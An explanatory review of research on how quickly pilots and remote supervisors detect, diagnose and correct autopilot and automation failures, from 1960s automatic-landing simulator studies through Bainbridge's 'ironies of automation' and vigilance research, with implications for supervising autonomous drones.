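# How quickly people detect and correct automation errors in flight, and what this means for remote supervisors of autonomous aircraft

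## The steps from error to recovery, and the time available for them

An aircraft flies on automation when equipment, rather than a person, moves its controls or chooses its path. On most airline flights, an autopilot steers from shortly after take-off until shortly before landing while two pilots watch it. The equipment is reliable, but when it errs, someone may have to notice, work out what has gone wrong and correct it before the aircraft can no longer be recovered. The time available depends on the error. Since the 1960s, researchers have measured how long people take to respond, first with airline pilots in simulators and more recently with people on the ground who oversee several uncrewed aircraft at once. The measured times range from about a second to more than four minutes, and some people never respond.

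### Who is watching, and what they watch

A pilot aboard sits at the controls, feels the aircraft move and can fly it manually at once. A remote pilot controls or directs one uncrewed aircraft from the ground over a data link, and has instruments and perhaps a camera picture but cannot feel the aircraft move. A remote supervisor, also on the ground, oversees one or more aircraft that fly themselves. The supervisor cannot fly them manually and intervenes by command, for instance by ordering an aircraft to hold, turn back or land.

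American drone rules are moving towards remote supervision. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2016 rule, most commercial operators need a waiver to fly a drone out of sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that, in practice, a pilot or a network of observers must watch the drone for the whole flight. The proposed Part 108 would make flights beyond sight routine. Its "operations supervisor" is responsible for a company's overall safety, compliance and training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). The role nearest to a remote supervisor is instead the "flight coordinator". Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

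Automation also varies, mainly in how much it decides without a person. An autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold an attitude, heading or path it is given. A flight management system stores the route that people enter, computes the path and speed along it, and sends guidance commands to the autopilot. (Both descriptions follow FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the guidance for certifying autopilots on large aeroplanes.) An autonomous aircraft chooses the route itself, and may also decide when to abandon the trip and where to divert. It can therefore make a new kind of error by choosing a bad route, which the autopilot will still follow accurately.

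### The chain and its inequality

In March and April 1967, a team working for the FAA tested how airline pilots handled failures during simulated automatic landings. The team's report, *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968), started from the premise that something or someone must detect the failure, process the information and take corrective action. In 1976, R. E. Curry and E. G. Gai split the response to a failure into three functions, which Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, lists as detection, identification and correction. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, identification is working out what is wrong, and correction is acting on it.

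People can fail at any of these steps. In a NASA experiment, Marquez and Ramirez tested ten pilots in a simulated lunar lander and counted a success only when the pilot both noticed a failure and correctly named its source, a thruster or the radar (*Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*). Vreuls and colleagues marked a response as incorrect if the pilot diagnosed the failure correctly but took an action that did not match the diagnosis. A pilot who called out a fault in pitch (nose up or down) and then disconnected the autopilot's roll channel had detected and identified the failure but not corrected it.

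In practice, people can often correct an error before they identify its cause, and they have to when a failure develops fast. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, put private and professional pilots in a light aircraft simulator and made the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows bank and pitch, drift slowly to one side. The autopilot followed the false reading and banked the aircraft. The pilots levelled the wings after 22 seconds on average, helped by a faint horizon between the cloud layers, but took 59 seconds on average to identify the indicator as the cause.

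Conversely, an early first correction may leave the fault in place. In another of their tests, the motor that adjusts the pitch trim, a setting that relieves the pilot of steady force on the controls, ran away nose-up. The pilots first acted after about 10 seconds on average, but took 35 seconds to pull the circuit breaker, the only action that cured the fault.

For a remote supervisor the three functions leave out some of the time that matters. Between identifying and correcting there is a decision, which may be trivial (disconnect the autopilot) or hard (choose between two airports in poor weather). The data link adds a delay in each direction, since the picture of the aircraft reaches the ground late and the command reaches the aircraft late. After that the aircraft itself needs time to recover. A roll has to stop and reverse, or a dive has to flatten out, and either can use up height.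 All of this has to fit inside the time available, which runs from the start of the error until it is too late to recover the aircraft safely:

**detection + identification + decision + correction + command delay + aircraft's recovery ≤ time available**

The first four terms make up the response time, which runs from the start of the error to the person's first corrective action. Only the upward half of the link delay is a separate term, because the detection time already includes the downward half. Detection time is measured from the start of the error, not from when it appears on a screen. Where steps overlap, as they did for the pilots who levelled the wings before finding the bad instrument, the total is shorter by the amount of the overlap.

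Studies start timing responses at different points, which can make a large difference to the result. Vreuls and colleagues used a simulated warning system that took 5 seconds to detect an autopilot control failure and turn on its light. A pilot who acted 2 seconds after the light came on would have had a response time of 7 seconds, counted from the failure. Takeover time is a different measure, which runs from an alert or a request to intervene until the person is in effective control.

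Sometimes a person cannot complete the steps in the time available, however quickly they act. If the data connection drops, a condition called lost link, the aircraft receives no commands. It then needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as holding or landing, that it can carry out without help.

### Kinds of error

A runaway failure, also called a hardover, drives a control quickly towards its limit. It is the most violent kind of failure and usually the easiest to notice, because the aircraft lurches.

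A slow failure, also called a soft failure or slowover, moves the aircraft gradually off its path. In the slow pitch failures of the 1967 experiment, the nose of the simulated jet rose or sank at about a quarter of a degree per second. The FAA cautions that a crew may not sense such a failure from the aircraft's motion until the aircraft is well off its path, and that a sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant time unless a bank-angle alert warns the crew.

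In a passive failure, the automation stops correcting without moving any control. The aircraft continues as before until a gust or a turn in its planned path reveals that nothing is steering. How soon someone notices the failure therefore depends as much on how gusty the air is as on the person watching.

A runaway is easy to notice but leaves little time to respond, while a slow failure leaves more time, much of which may pass before anyone notices the problem. For the most violent failures, it may be best to rely on automatic correction instead of people. Vreuls and colleagues observed that a monitoring device can correct an autopilot hardover almost before a pilot senses it.

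Whether an error triggers an alert matters as much as the speed of the failure. An alerted error sets off a light, a tone or a message, while a silent error must be noticed unaided. The pilots in the 1967 experiment faced a silent error in which the gyroscope behind the attitude display shifted by three to six degrees and then behaved erratically, with no warning flag on the instrument. Putting an alarm on everything would not solve this, because every monitor needs a threshold, and a tighter threshold catches more real faults but also causes more false alarms, which people learn to discount. People can also miss an alert. Two of the 29 pilots in the first of the two studies by Beringer and Harris never heard the trim warning, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing, and reacted only to what the aircraft did.

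All the examples so far are control failures, in which some part of the aircraft has stopped working. An autonomous aircraft can also make a bad decision while every part works. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended. It defines an error as a wrong action or omission by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause a failure but is not itself one. "Automation error" in the ordinary sense covers both, but the distinction matters here because a wrong decision gives a supervisor so little to see. If the aircraft diverts to an airport where fog is about to close the runway, the instrument readings are consistent and the flight path is smooth. The only sign is a mismatch between the plan and a fact about the world that the software may not have, so such errors usually trigger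 no alert.

### From four seconds to fifteen minutes

For a steady roll, the time available is roughly the bank angle left before the limit divided by the roll rate. Beringer and Harris calculated this for light aircraft, taking 60 degrees of bank as the limit. If the servo that moves the ailerons runs away and rolls the aircraft at 15 degrees a second, it goes from wings level to 60 degrees in 4 seconds. At 5 degrees a second, the usual rate when an autopilot commands a roll, it takes 12 seconds. An aircraft already banked 30 degrees in a turn has half as much time if the failure rolls it further the same way.

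| Roll rate | Time to 60° from wings level | Time to 60° from a 30° turn |
|---|---|---|
| 15° a second | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 5° a second | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1° a second | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

Sixty degrees of bank is a certification limit, and pilots can recover from steeper banks if they have enough height. The FAA lists a bank of more than 60 degrees en route among the effects that earlier certification programmes judged "hazardous", one grade below "catastrophic". For flight below 1,000 feet the limit is 30 degrees, which an aircraft rolling at 15 degrees a second from wings level reaches in 2 seconds.

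The person does not get all of that time. Suppose, with invented figures, a command takes half a second to reach the aircraft and the roll takes another second to stop. That leaves 2.5 of the 4 seconds for noticing, deciding and acting. When Beringer and Harris made the roll servo run away in their simulator, the median pilot first responded after 3.1 seconds, with both hands within reach of the controls.

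A wrong decision can leave far more time for recovery. For example, an autonomous aircraft with fuel for 50 minutes might set off towards the foggy airport, 30 minutes ahead, when the only usable alternative is 20 minutes behind it. After *t* minutes it has fuel for 50 − *t* minutes and is 20 + *t* minutes from the alternative. Ignoring wind and fuel reserves, it must turn back while 50 − *t* is at least 20 + *t*, which means within 15 minutes. How quickly a supervisor must respond therefore depends on the error. A supervisor who needs a full minute would be too late to correct the runaway roll but would have 14 minutes to spare when correcting the bad diversion, provided that something prompts them to check the weather.

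### Why the average is the wrong number

Suppose ten supervisors face the same failure, and each must respond within 6 seconds to save their aircraft. In this invented example, nine respond after 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 19 seconds, and the tenth never notices. Two of the ten aircraft are lost, yet the design looks safe when judged by either the mean for the nine who responded (5 seconds) or the median for all ten (3.5 seconds).

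A designer must allow 5 seconds to cover eight of these ten people and 19 seconds to cover nine. The tenth never responds, so no allowance is long enough, and that person needs either an alert that is hard to miss or an aircraft that acts without waiting for a response. The mean response time leaves this person out, because someone who never responds has no response time to include.

Real measurements are skewed in the same way. After the runaway roll servo, the 24 pilots Beringer and Harris tested took an average of 7.3 seconds to disconnect the autopilot, with a median of 3.1 seconds and a maximum of 42.8. Every pilot had made some response within 5 seconds, and most were holding the wheel against the roll before or as they disconnected, so the slowest time does not represent a lost aircraft. But it pulls the mean to more than twice the median, and a designer could not learn of it from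 either figure.

Response times can leave out pilots who never notice or diagnose a failure. When the same researchers made the simulated aircraft's pitch drift at a fifth of a degree per second, three of 29 pilots never diagnosed the failure and flew by hand against an autopilot that was still engaged. The researchers excluded those three from the averages. Vreuls and colleagues scored any failure that a pilot had not seen within 30 seconds as "no detection" and counted it separately from the response times.

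Beringer and Harris advised regulators to base the response allowance, the few seconds of recognition and reaction that a certification test assumes, on the distribution of pilots' response times. For some failures, they wrote, the allowance should be long enough for at least 75% of pilots. That leaves up to one pilot in four too slow, which is tolerable only where a late response seldom leads to the loss of the aircraft. Where a late response is fatal, the design has to cover much rarer, slower responders, and experiments of this size cannot find them. Even if all 29 pilots in a trial responded in time, the true share who would be late could, at the usual 95% confidence, be as high as one in ten.

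## The 1960s and 1970s: pilots watching automatic landings

In 1967 the FAA was preparing for Category III landings, made in fog so thick that pilots may see the runway only in the last moments or not at all. The autopilot follows one radio beam, the localizer, to line up with the runway and another, the glideslope, to descend to it. At about 50 feet it raises the nose to soften the touchdown, a manoeuvre called the flare. A pilot who can see the runway slide to one side knows that something is wrong, but in fog the pilot has only the instruments to go by and only seconds before reaching the ground.

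Vreuls and colleagues saw several problems with relying on an electronic monitor instead of a pilot. An error that signals a failure in one situation may be normal in another, so a fixed threshold will cause some false alarms. If the monitor only turns on a light, a false alarm does little harm at first. If it also disconnects the autopilot, a false alarm leaves the pilot flying by hand near the ground in fog. The monitor must also be more reliable than the equipment it checks, which favors a simple device, but judging a whole approach and landing requires a complicated one. Pilots are slower than a monitor, but they have long memories and can apply their experience.

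The team chose to leave detection to the pilot wherever possible and to give equipment only the tasks that pilots had been shown to be unable to do in time. The team measured how quickly pilots react, because guesses would not have been enough to identify those tasks.

### An experiment with 702 approaches

The 18 pilots came from seven airlines, the FAA and the US Air Force, and averaged nearly 17,000 flying hours. Each flew 39 recorded approaches, 702 in all, in a stationary Boeing 707-720B simulator with frosted windows. On most approaches the autopilot failed in either pitch or roll, somewhere between 450 and 100 feet. The failure was either passive or slow. A slow roll failure banked the aircraft at about 0.3 degrees per second, close to the rate of the slow pitch failures. The pilot had to call out the failure, disconnect the autopilot in that axis, and fly it by hand while the autopilot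 flew the other.

The pilots flew with three levels of warning. At the lowest level, they had only the small flags that appear on an instrument when it loses its signal, and these did not respond to autopilot failures. The next level added a single caution light. The highest added a panel with separate red lights for pitch and roll, each of which was also the button that disconnected the failed axis.

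| Warning | Passive failures missed | Mean response, passive | Slow failures missed | Mean response, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 21 of 72 | 15.68 seconds | 2 of 72 | 7.15 seconds |
| Caution light | 16 of 72 | 14.34 seconds | 2 of 72 | 6.82 seconds |
| Caution light and panel | 2 of 72 | 8.43 seconds | 1 of 72 | 7.18 seconds |

In total, the pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures and 5 of 216 slow ones. Later writers often quote these totals, but they combine all three levels of warning and so understate how often unaided pilots missed failures. With flags alone, pilots failed to see 29% of the passive failures within 30 seconds.

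A slow failure makes the autopilot do something odd, whereas in a passive failure it doesn't do something it should. The pilot has to notice this despite turbulence and the autopilot's ordinary small corrections. No single instrument was enough to reveal the failure. When pilots responded to a pitch failure, the nose had moved by only about 0.6 degrees on average, which the researchers thought was too little to have alerted anyone. They concluded that pilots were combining several small discrepancies, which probably differed from pilot to pilot.

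The aircraft descended 146 feet during an average response to a passive failure with flags alone, compared with 68 feet for a slow failure. At that average response time, a pilot whose autopilot failed passively at 140 feet would not have responded before touchdown.

Adding the caution light made little difference, because the pilots still had to work out whether the autopilot or a display had failed, and in which axis. It may also have encouraged guessing. In the passive-failure trials, misses fell from 21 to 16, but reports of failures that had not happened rose from two to four and incorrect responses from three to four. These numbers are small, but the researchers also interpreted them as a sign of guessing. The panel worked much better. The simulated monitor needed 5 seconds to detect a passive failure, and pilots given the panel responded about 3.4 seconds after the lights came on.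 The team concluded that a warning should show the pilot what to do as well as what is wrong.

Even the panel did not speed up responses to slow failures. Pilots responded after about 7 seconds without help, so a light that came on at 5 seconds gave them little extra time. A warning shortens the response only if it arrives well before the person would have noticed the failure unaided.

### The last hundred feet

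On 54 approaches, the autopilot flew normally to 50 feet and then failed to begin the flare. The only warning was that a light did not come on when it should have. Pilots missed this failure 37 times, and the simulated aircraft hit the runway at an average of 464 feet per minute, above the researchers' limit of 360 for a successful landing.

Even pilots who noticed a problem this low had little time to act. At the approach's usual descent rate of about 640 feet per minute, the last 100 feet take a little over nine seconds, or slightly longer if the flare begins on time. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that this was too short for any complicated decision about whether to land or go around (abandon the landing and climb away). Two pilots who decided to go around at 20 feet hit the ground.

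Even so, 12 of the 22 pilots who answered the questionnaire wanted to make the decision themselves. The 22 included four who had helped to prepare the experiment. The question did not specify a height, and several pilots said separately that below 100 or 200 feet they would prefer a plain instruction to abort. The researchers expected pilots to accept such an instruction at those heights if it was reliable.

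All these results come from pilots who were expecting failures. Every approach contained at least one, and the pilots must have realised this early on. They had only the instruments to look at, and they were searching for faults. An airline pilot may go years without seeing an autopilot fail on approach, and would probably respond later. However, the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and the experimenter in the co-pilot's seat did not help to find failures, so in these respects detection was harder than in a real aircraft. Still, even pilots who were expecting failures missed more than a quarter of the passive ones when they had neither the caution light nor the panel.

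### How a watcher decides that something is wrong

In the 1970s researchers began to describe this kind of watching mathematically. *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing* (Gai and Curry, 1977) presents a model with two stages. In the first, the pilot continually predicts what each instrument should show and compares the prediction with the reading. Gai and Curry represented this with a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. They added noise to account for the pilot's attention being split between instruments. In the second stage, the pilot adds up the differences over time and declares a failure once the total passes a threshold.

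The model explains why detection takes time even when the evidence is on the display from the start. Leave out the noise, and suppose that the threshold is *A*. If an instrument suddenly reads wrong by a constant amount *e*, the total grows as *e* × *t*, and the pilot notices after a time

***t* = *A* / *e***

so an error twice as large takes half as long to notice. If instead the error grows steadily from zero at a rate *k*, the total grows as ½*kt*², and the pilot notices after

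***t* = √(2*A* / *k*)**

A drift that is four times slower therefore takes twice as long to notice. In a passive failure, *k* is zero until a gust or a turn pushes the aircraft off its path, so no evidence accumulates before then. The pilot could use a lower threshold to notice failures sooner, but would then sometimes mistake ordinary noise for a failure, as an electronic monitor does.

A very slow drift may never reach the threshold. In Gai and Curry's 1975 account of the model, the first stage reduces to a high-pass filter, which lets quick changes through and blocks slow ones. In effect, the pilot's idea of what is normal gradually shifts to match the drifting instrument.

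Gai and Curry tested the model on pilots who watched automatic landings in a simulator while the glideslope or airspeed indicator went wrong. As the model predicts, the pilots detected larger errors faster. They also detected glideslope errors faster than airspeed errors. But Gawron reports that only two pilots took part, too few to establish how well the model fits pilots in general.

### Does flying by hand help?

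The 1967 experiment gave a first hint that pilots would not detect failures better if they flew by hand instead of monitoring. Besides autopilot failures, the team introduced failures in the captain's displays. Pilots who were only monitoring missed 2 of 216 display failures, while those flying pitch by hand missed 24 of 216 and those flying roll by hand missed 34. However, the comparison was uneven because pilots flew by hand only after the autopilot had failed in that axis, so each display failure was their second emergency within a minute or so. Hand-flying may have taken up their attention, or they may have relaxed after dealing with the first failure.

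Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, made a fairer comparison. Fifteen professional pilots flew simulated landings in zero visibility in four ways: with the autopilot flying everything, with the pilot flying only pitch or only the lateral axis, and entirely by hand. Ephrath and Curry also varied the wind and measured workload by how quickly pilots responded to an unrelated signal. Pilots detected a failure significantly faster in an axis they were monitoring than in one they were flying. According to Gawron, every undetected failure was in a hand-flown axis. Gawron's review also states that workload rose with automation, but Ephrath and Curry reported that it was lowest when the pilot only monitored.

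Experiments with simpler tasks suggested the opposite. In a tracking task, a person uses a stick to keep a marker on a target on a screen. A failure is a sudden change in how the marker responds to the stick. In an early tracking experiment, Young found that people who only watched took two to five times as long to notice the change as people who controlled the marker.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tried to explain the contradiction. They trained five student pilots on a two-dimensional tracking task. Normally the stick mainly set the marker's speed. After a failure it mainly set the marker's acceleration, which made the marker sluggish at first and then prone to overshoot. The student held the stick in half the trials, and a simulated autopilot did the tracking in the rest, with its delay adjusted to make it about as accurate as that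 student. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change, and had six seconds before the system returned to normal.

All five students detected failures faster when they were controlling, but they also caught fewer of them. On the tracking task alone, the students' individual scores averaged 48% of failures detected by hand and 69% when watching, while false alarms were only slightly more common when watching. Wickens and Kessel therefore described the watchers as slower but somewhat more accurate. According to Gawron, detection was both faster and more accurate under hand control in the pair's experiments the following year. The evidence on speed is therefore more consistent than the evidence on accuracy.

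Wickens and Kessel thought that people holding the stick responded faster than those only watching because they could feel what their hand was doing as well as see the screen. They could compare each movement with its result, and when the marker started to respond differently, they had to move their hand differently to keep it on target.

Later tests gave the explanation mixed support. Kessel and Wickens compared a stick that resisted movement with one that moved freely. They expected people with the free stick to be worse at detecting failures, but they were no worse. This counts against the force on the hand as the important signal, although people using a free stick can still sense where their hand is. Another of their experiments supported the idea that watchers and people controlling by hand use separate sources of information. Mental arithmetic made watchers worse at detecting failures,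 but a second tracking task did not. For people controlling by hand, the second tracking task did more harm than the arithmetic.

Wickens and Kessel pointed out in advance that hand control can also hide a failure, because a skilled controller may adapt so well that the marker stays on target. The screen then looks normal, and the only remaining evidence is what the controller feels through the hand, which people tend to trust less than what they see. McDonnell had earlier described people who adapted to a change without noticing it.

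### Rouse's reconciliation

Gawron quotes W. B. Rouse's 1981 proposal for reconciling these results. Rouse proposed that controlling by hand helps a person detect failures if it provides cues that reveal them and the workload is low enough for the person to use those cues. Otherwise, it takes attention away from looking for failures.

The first condition explains most of the conflict. The failure changed how the system responded to the person's hand in the tracking experiments, but not in the landing experiment. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023) describes the landing failures as gradual deviations from the proper path, reaching about 1.25 degrees after 100 seconds in the lateral axis. If the pilot was flying that axis by hand, the flight director (guidance bars that show how to steer) led the aircraft off course. The aircraft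 still handled normally, so a pilot who followed the bars accurately would have felt nothing unusual. The pilot could have detected the error only by checking the other instruments, and a busy pilot had less time to do that.

There is less evidence that workload alone explains the difference. Wickens and Kessel gave their students a second task to do with the other hand. This made detection worse in both modes, but the students still detected failures faster when controlling by hand. Ephrath and Curry, who got the opposite result, separated out the effect of workload statistically and also concluded that whether a pilot was flying or monitoring had its own effect. For a designer, then, whether a person should fly or watch depends mainly on where the evidence of the failure will appear.

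### The question revisited at Delft

Researchers at Delft University of Technology revisited the problem in a modern simulator, using failures that an autopilot can hide. They had in mind accidents like that of a China Airlines Boeing 747 in 1985. One engine lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept the wings level despite the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

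*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator set up as a Piper Seneca, a light twin-engine propeller plane. Each pilot experienced two silent errors, once on autopilot and once by hand. In one, the left engine lost all power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and slowly pitched the nose up, while the elevator, which controls pitch, became less effective. The researchers told the pilots that their task was to judge the simulator's realism, and mixed in four other flights to make the failures less predictable. The pilots thought aloud, and detection time ran from the start of the problem until they said something was wrong.

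| Problem | Mean detection time on autopilot | Mean detection time by hand | Range on autopilot | Range by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.40 seconds | 20.75 seconds | 9–39 seconds | 8–42 seconds |
| Icing | 77.70 seconds | 69.80 seconds | 52–95 seconds | 37–92 seconds |

Flying by hand made no measurable difference for the engine failure. For icing, pilots flying by hand were about 8 seconds faster on average, but the evidence is borderline, because a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time even if flying by hand made no difference.

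This pattern fits Rouse's proposal. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots first noticed the engine failure from the gauge showing falling manifold pressure, a measure of engine power, which they were free to watch because they weren't flying by hand. When flying by hand, 13 first noticed it from the aircraft's tendency to roll and yaw. Both modes gave pilots a good cue, and they noticed the failure about equally quickly in each. No gauge showed the icing. Pilots flying by hand noticed that they had to keep trimming the nose down, but on autopilot the only early sign was the control column creeping forward as the autopilot compensated.

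With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots missed that sign and noticed the icing only as the aircraft began to stall, when the column had already moved all the way forward. Two pilots flying by hand also noticed only at the stall, apparently because they had been correcting the pitch without being aware of it, much as Wickens and Kessel had warned nearly 50 years earlier.

On autopilot, the biggest difference was between pilots who touched the column and those who did not. Eleven of the 13 who rested their hands on it noticed the icing before the stall, compared with one of the other seven. Pilots with their hands on the column detected the icing about 23 seconds earlier on average, and van den Eijkel's thesis gives medians of 69 and 92 seconds. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Still, the difference is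 large and has an obvious physical explanation. It was also specific to the icing. During the engine failure, 13 pilots had their hands on the column, but none gave its movement as the first cue, because they had already noticed the gauge or the airspeed.

This cue exists only if the autopilot moves the pilot's controls along with the aircraft's control surfaces. Most current aircraft work this way, according to van den Eijkel and colleagues, but newer designs are moving to electronic controls that stay still. A remote supervisor has no column, and would also miss the change in pitch that alerted the eight late pilots unless a display showed it. To replace the column, the display would need to show how much control the autopilot is using to hold the aircraft steady and how much it has left, because the flight path alone would look normal until shortly before the stall.

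These times cannot be applied directly to airliners. The pilots flew alone in an unfamiliar cockpit, and a jet airliner would have sounded alerts for an engine failure or an approaching stall. The pilots were also probably more vigilant in a simulator than on an ordinary flight. Some noticed the problem without identifying its cause. Only six suggested icing, while others suspected a jammed elevator, a runaway trim motor, or cargo or passengers shifting in the cabin.

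## The 1980s and 1990s: why people who watch automation respond late

The pilots in the landing experiments expected failures and watched for only a few minutes at a time, whereas airline pilots watch for hours. By 1980, airliners carried enough automation for this difference to matter. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, suspected that cockpits might already be more automated than was best for safety.

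### Two early warnings

Curry had helped to run the landing experiments, which mostly measured how fast pilots noticed a failure. The incident reports that he and Wiener collected suggested that pilots could also be slow to act after noticing one. In one report, the autopilot followed a bend in the glideslope beam 500 feet above the ground and pitched the nose sharply down. The pilot was fully aware of this but did not react until the aircraft was dangerously low. In another, the autopilot turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. Someone noticed immediately, yet the aircraft turned more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted. Airliners seldom turn faster than 3 degrees a second, so the pilot probably waited 15 seconds or more. The reports were too brief to show why the pilots waited. Wiener and Curry asked whether people need to "warm up" when they go from watching to controlling, but they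 had no measurements to test this.

Wiener and Curry complained that autopilots failed "gracefully", meaning so gently that nobody noticed. The autopilot of a Pan American Boeing 707 disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet in a spiral before the crew recovered. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were investigating a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. While the captain and first officer struggled to reassemble the bulb fitting they had removed, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude chime sounded, and a radar controller who had seen the descent asked an ambiguous question, but the crew flew into the ground without realising that they had left their altitude. Wiener and Curry observed that monitoring usually comes second to whatever event demands attention.

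The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a more general case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples mainly from industrial plants and some from cockpits. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators have to watch for rare faults, which people do badly, and take over when one occurs, which requires skills that the automation has stopped them practising. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving abnormally.

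If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person watching it cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for those decisions, Bainbridge thought the watcher had "an impossible task".

She also explained why even a skilled, alert person needs time to take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In that time they made predictions and partly decided what to do next, which was more useful than having a list of current readings. Someone who has only been watching has not done this, and must rely on very little information if they have to act quickly.

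Bainbridge argued that the right response to a failure depends on the time available. If the process can safely continue for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For failures in between, operators may be able to "buy time" with a response they have practised until it needs no thought. Her example of a very fast process was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft, but a runaway roll servo that leaves 4 seconds to respond also fits her description of a failure too fast for people.

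Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements, but it has lasted well. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter and colleagues (2012) reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### What puts a person out of the loop

Researchers came to describe people as "out of the loop" when they have been watching automation rather than acting, and so lack the knowledge needed to take over quickly. Much of that knowledge is situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, the engineer Mica Endsley's company, divide the problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. A person can be slow at either for several reasons.

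**Vigilance loss.** Bainbridge cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, for the finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. According to Gawron, watchers in vigilance experiments did better when signals were longer, stronger or more frequent, and when researchers gave them stimulants, played loud noise or threatened them with electric shocks. The failures of good automation are rare and can be faint, which makes them harder to detect.

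Most vigilance experiments present many signals. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real operations by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People with other tasks often missed the failure and were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

People who watch automation may respond late partly because their minds wander. In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), six men steered a drone around obstacles on a radar screen for 45 minutes and, on another day, watched automation do the same job. About every two minutes, they reported where their attention had just been. The median rate of mind wandering was 40% in both conditions during the first half of the session. In the second half, it stayed at 40% when the men steered but rose to 80% when they watched.

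Physical inactivity cannot explain the difference, because the men had to press a button to acknowledge each automatic manoeuvre and so acted about as often in both conditions. But the study had only six participants, and Gouraud and colleagues did not report how quickly the men caught the one real error in each automated session. They also cite an earlier cockpit study by Casner and Schooler, who found no significant link between the level of automation and mind wandering, although pilots' minds wandered more when they were not interacting with anything.

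Much of the later work on over-trust builds on an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught about a third of these when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well in both conditions, so the low detection rate appeared only when people had other tasks to do at the same time.

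Gawron reports a 1996 summary in which Parasuraman, Molloy and two colleagues compared watching automation with doing the job by hand. People who monitored the engines themselves detected 70% of malfunctions, while those who monitored an automated system detected less than 40%. Pilots who monitored the automated system detected less than 60%. In another of their experiments, people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable.

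The usual name for this is complacency, which implies a fault in the person. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed signal does not prove it, since someone who divides their attention sensibly between several displays will still sometimes be looking elsewhere. A similar point applies to how much evidence a watcher needs. Suppose a person acts once a failure seems more likely than not. If they start out believing that the chance of a failure is *p*, and the instruments raise the logarithm of the odds at a steady rate *r*, they act after a time

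***t* = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *r***

If evidence of a failure builds up at an invented rate of one unit per second, someone who expects a failure on one flight in ten acts after 2.2 seconds, while someone who expects one in 100,000 acts after 11.5 seconds. Neither person is careless, and both correctly judge how often their equipment fails. Acting on weaker evidence would be faster but would cause more false alarms, as in Gai and Curry's model. Some of the delay therefore results from the automation's reliability, and telling people to be more careful will not remove it.

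People can also trust an alarm too much. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites the Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people aboard. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly. They relied on a warning system to catch such a mistake, but it failed without any sign. Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" where someone must notice a rare event quickly.

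**Passive processing.** A person looking at the right display can take in less information than if they had to use it. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) includes a driving puzzle that illustrates the tasks in this research. A driver who is running late and can afford four gallons of fuel must choose between three routes. The screen shows the fuel and time each route needs, and an expert system (a program that applies rules to recommend a choice) gives the probability that each is best. A person can work through the figures or simply accept the route with the highest probability.

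In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested how people doing a navigation task coped when an expert system that helped them decide failed. Before the failure, people's share of the decision ranged from deciding unaided to leaving everything to the system. People who had been out of the loop took longer to decide after the failure, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They had mostly kept track of what was on the screen but understood less of what it meant. People who had kept some control lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likeliest cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. Because the task involved choosing between written options, the result supports this explanation but doesn't show how many seconds a pilot or remote supervisor would lose.

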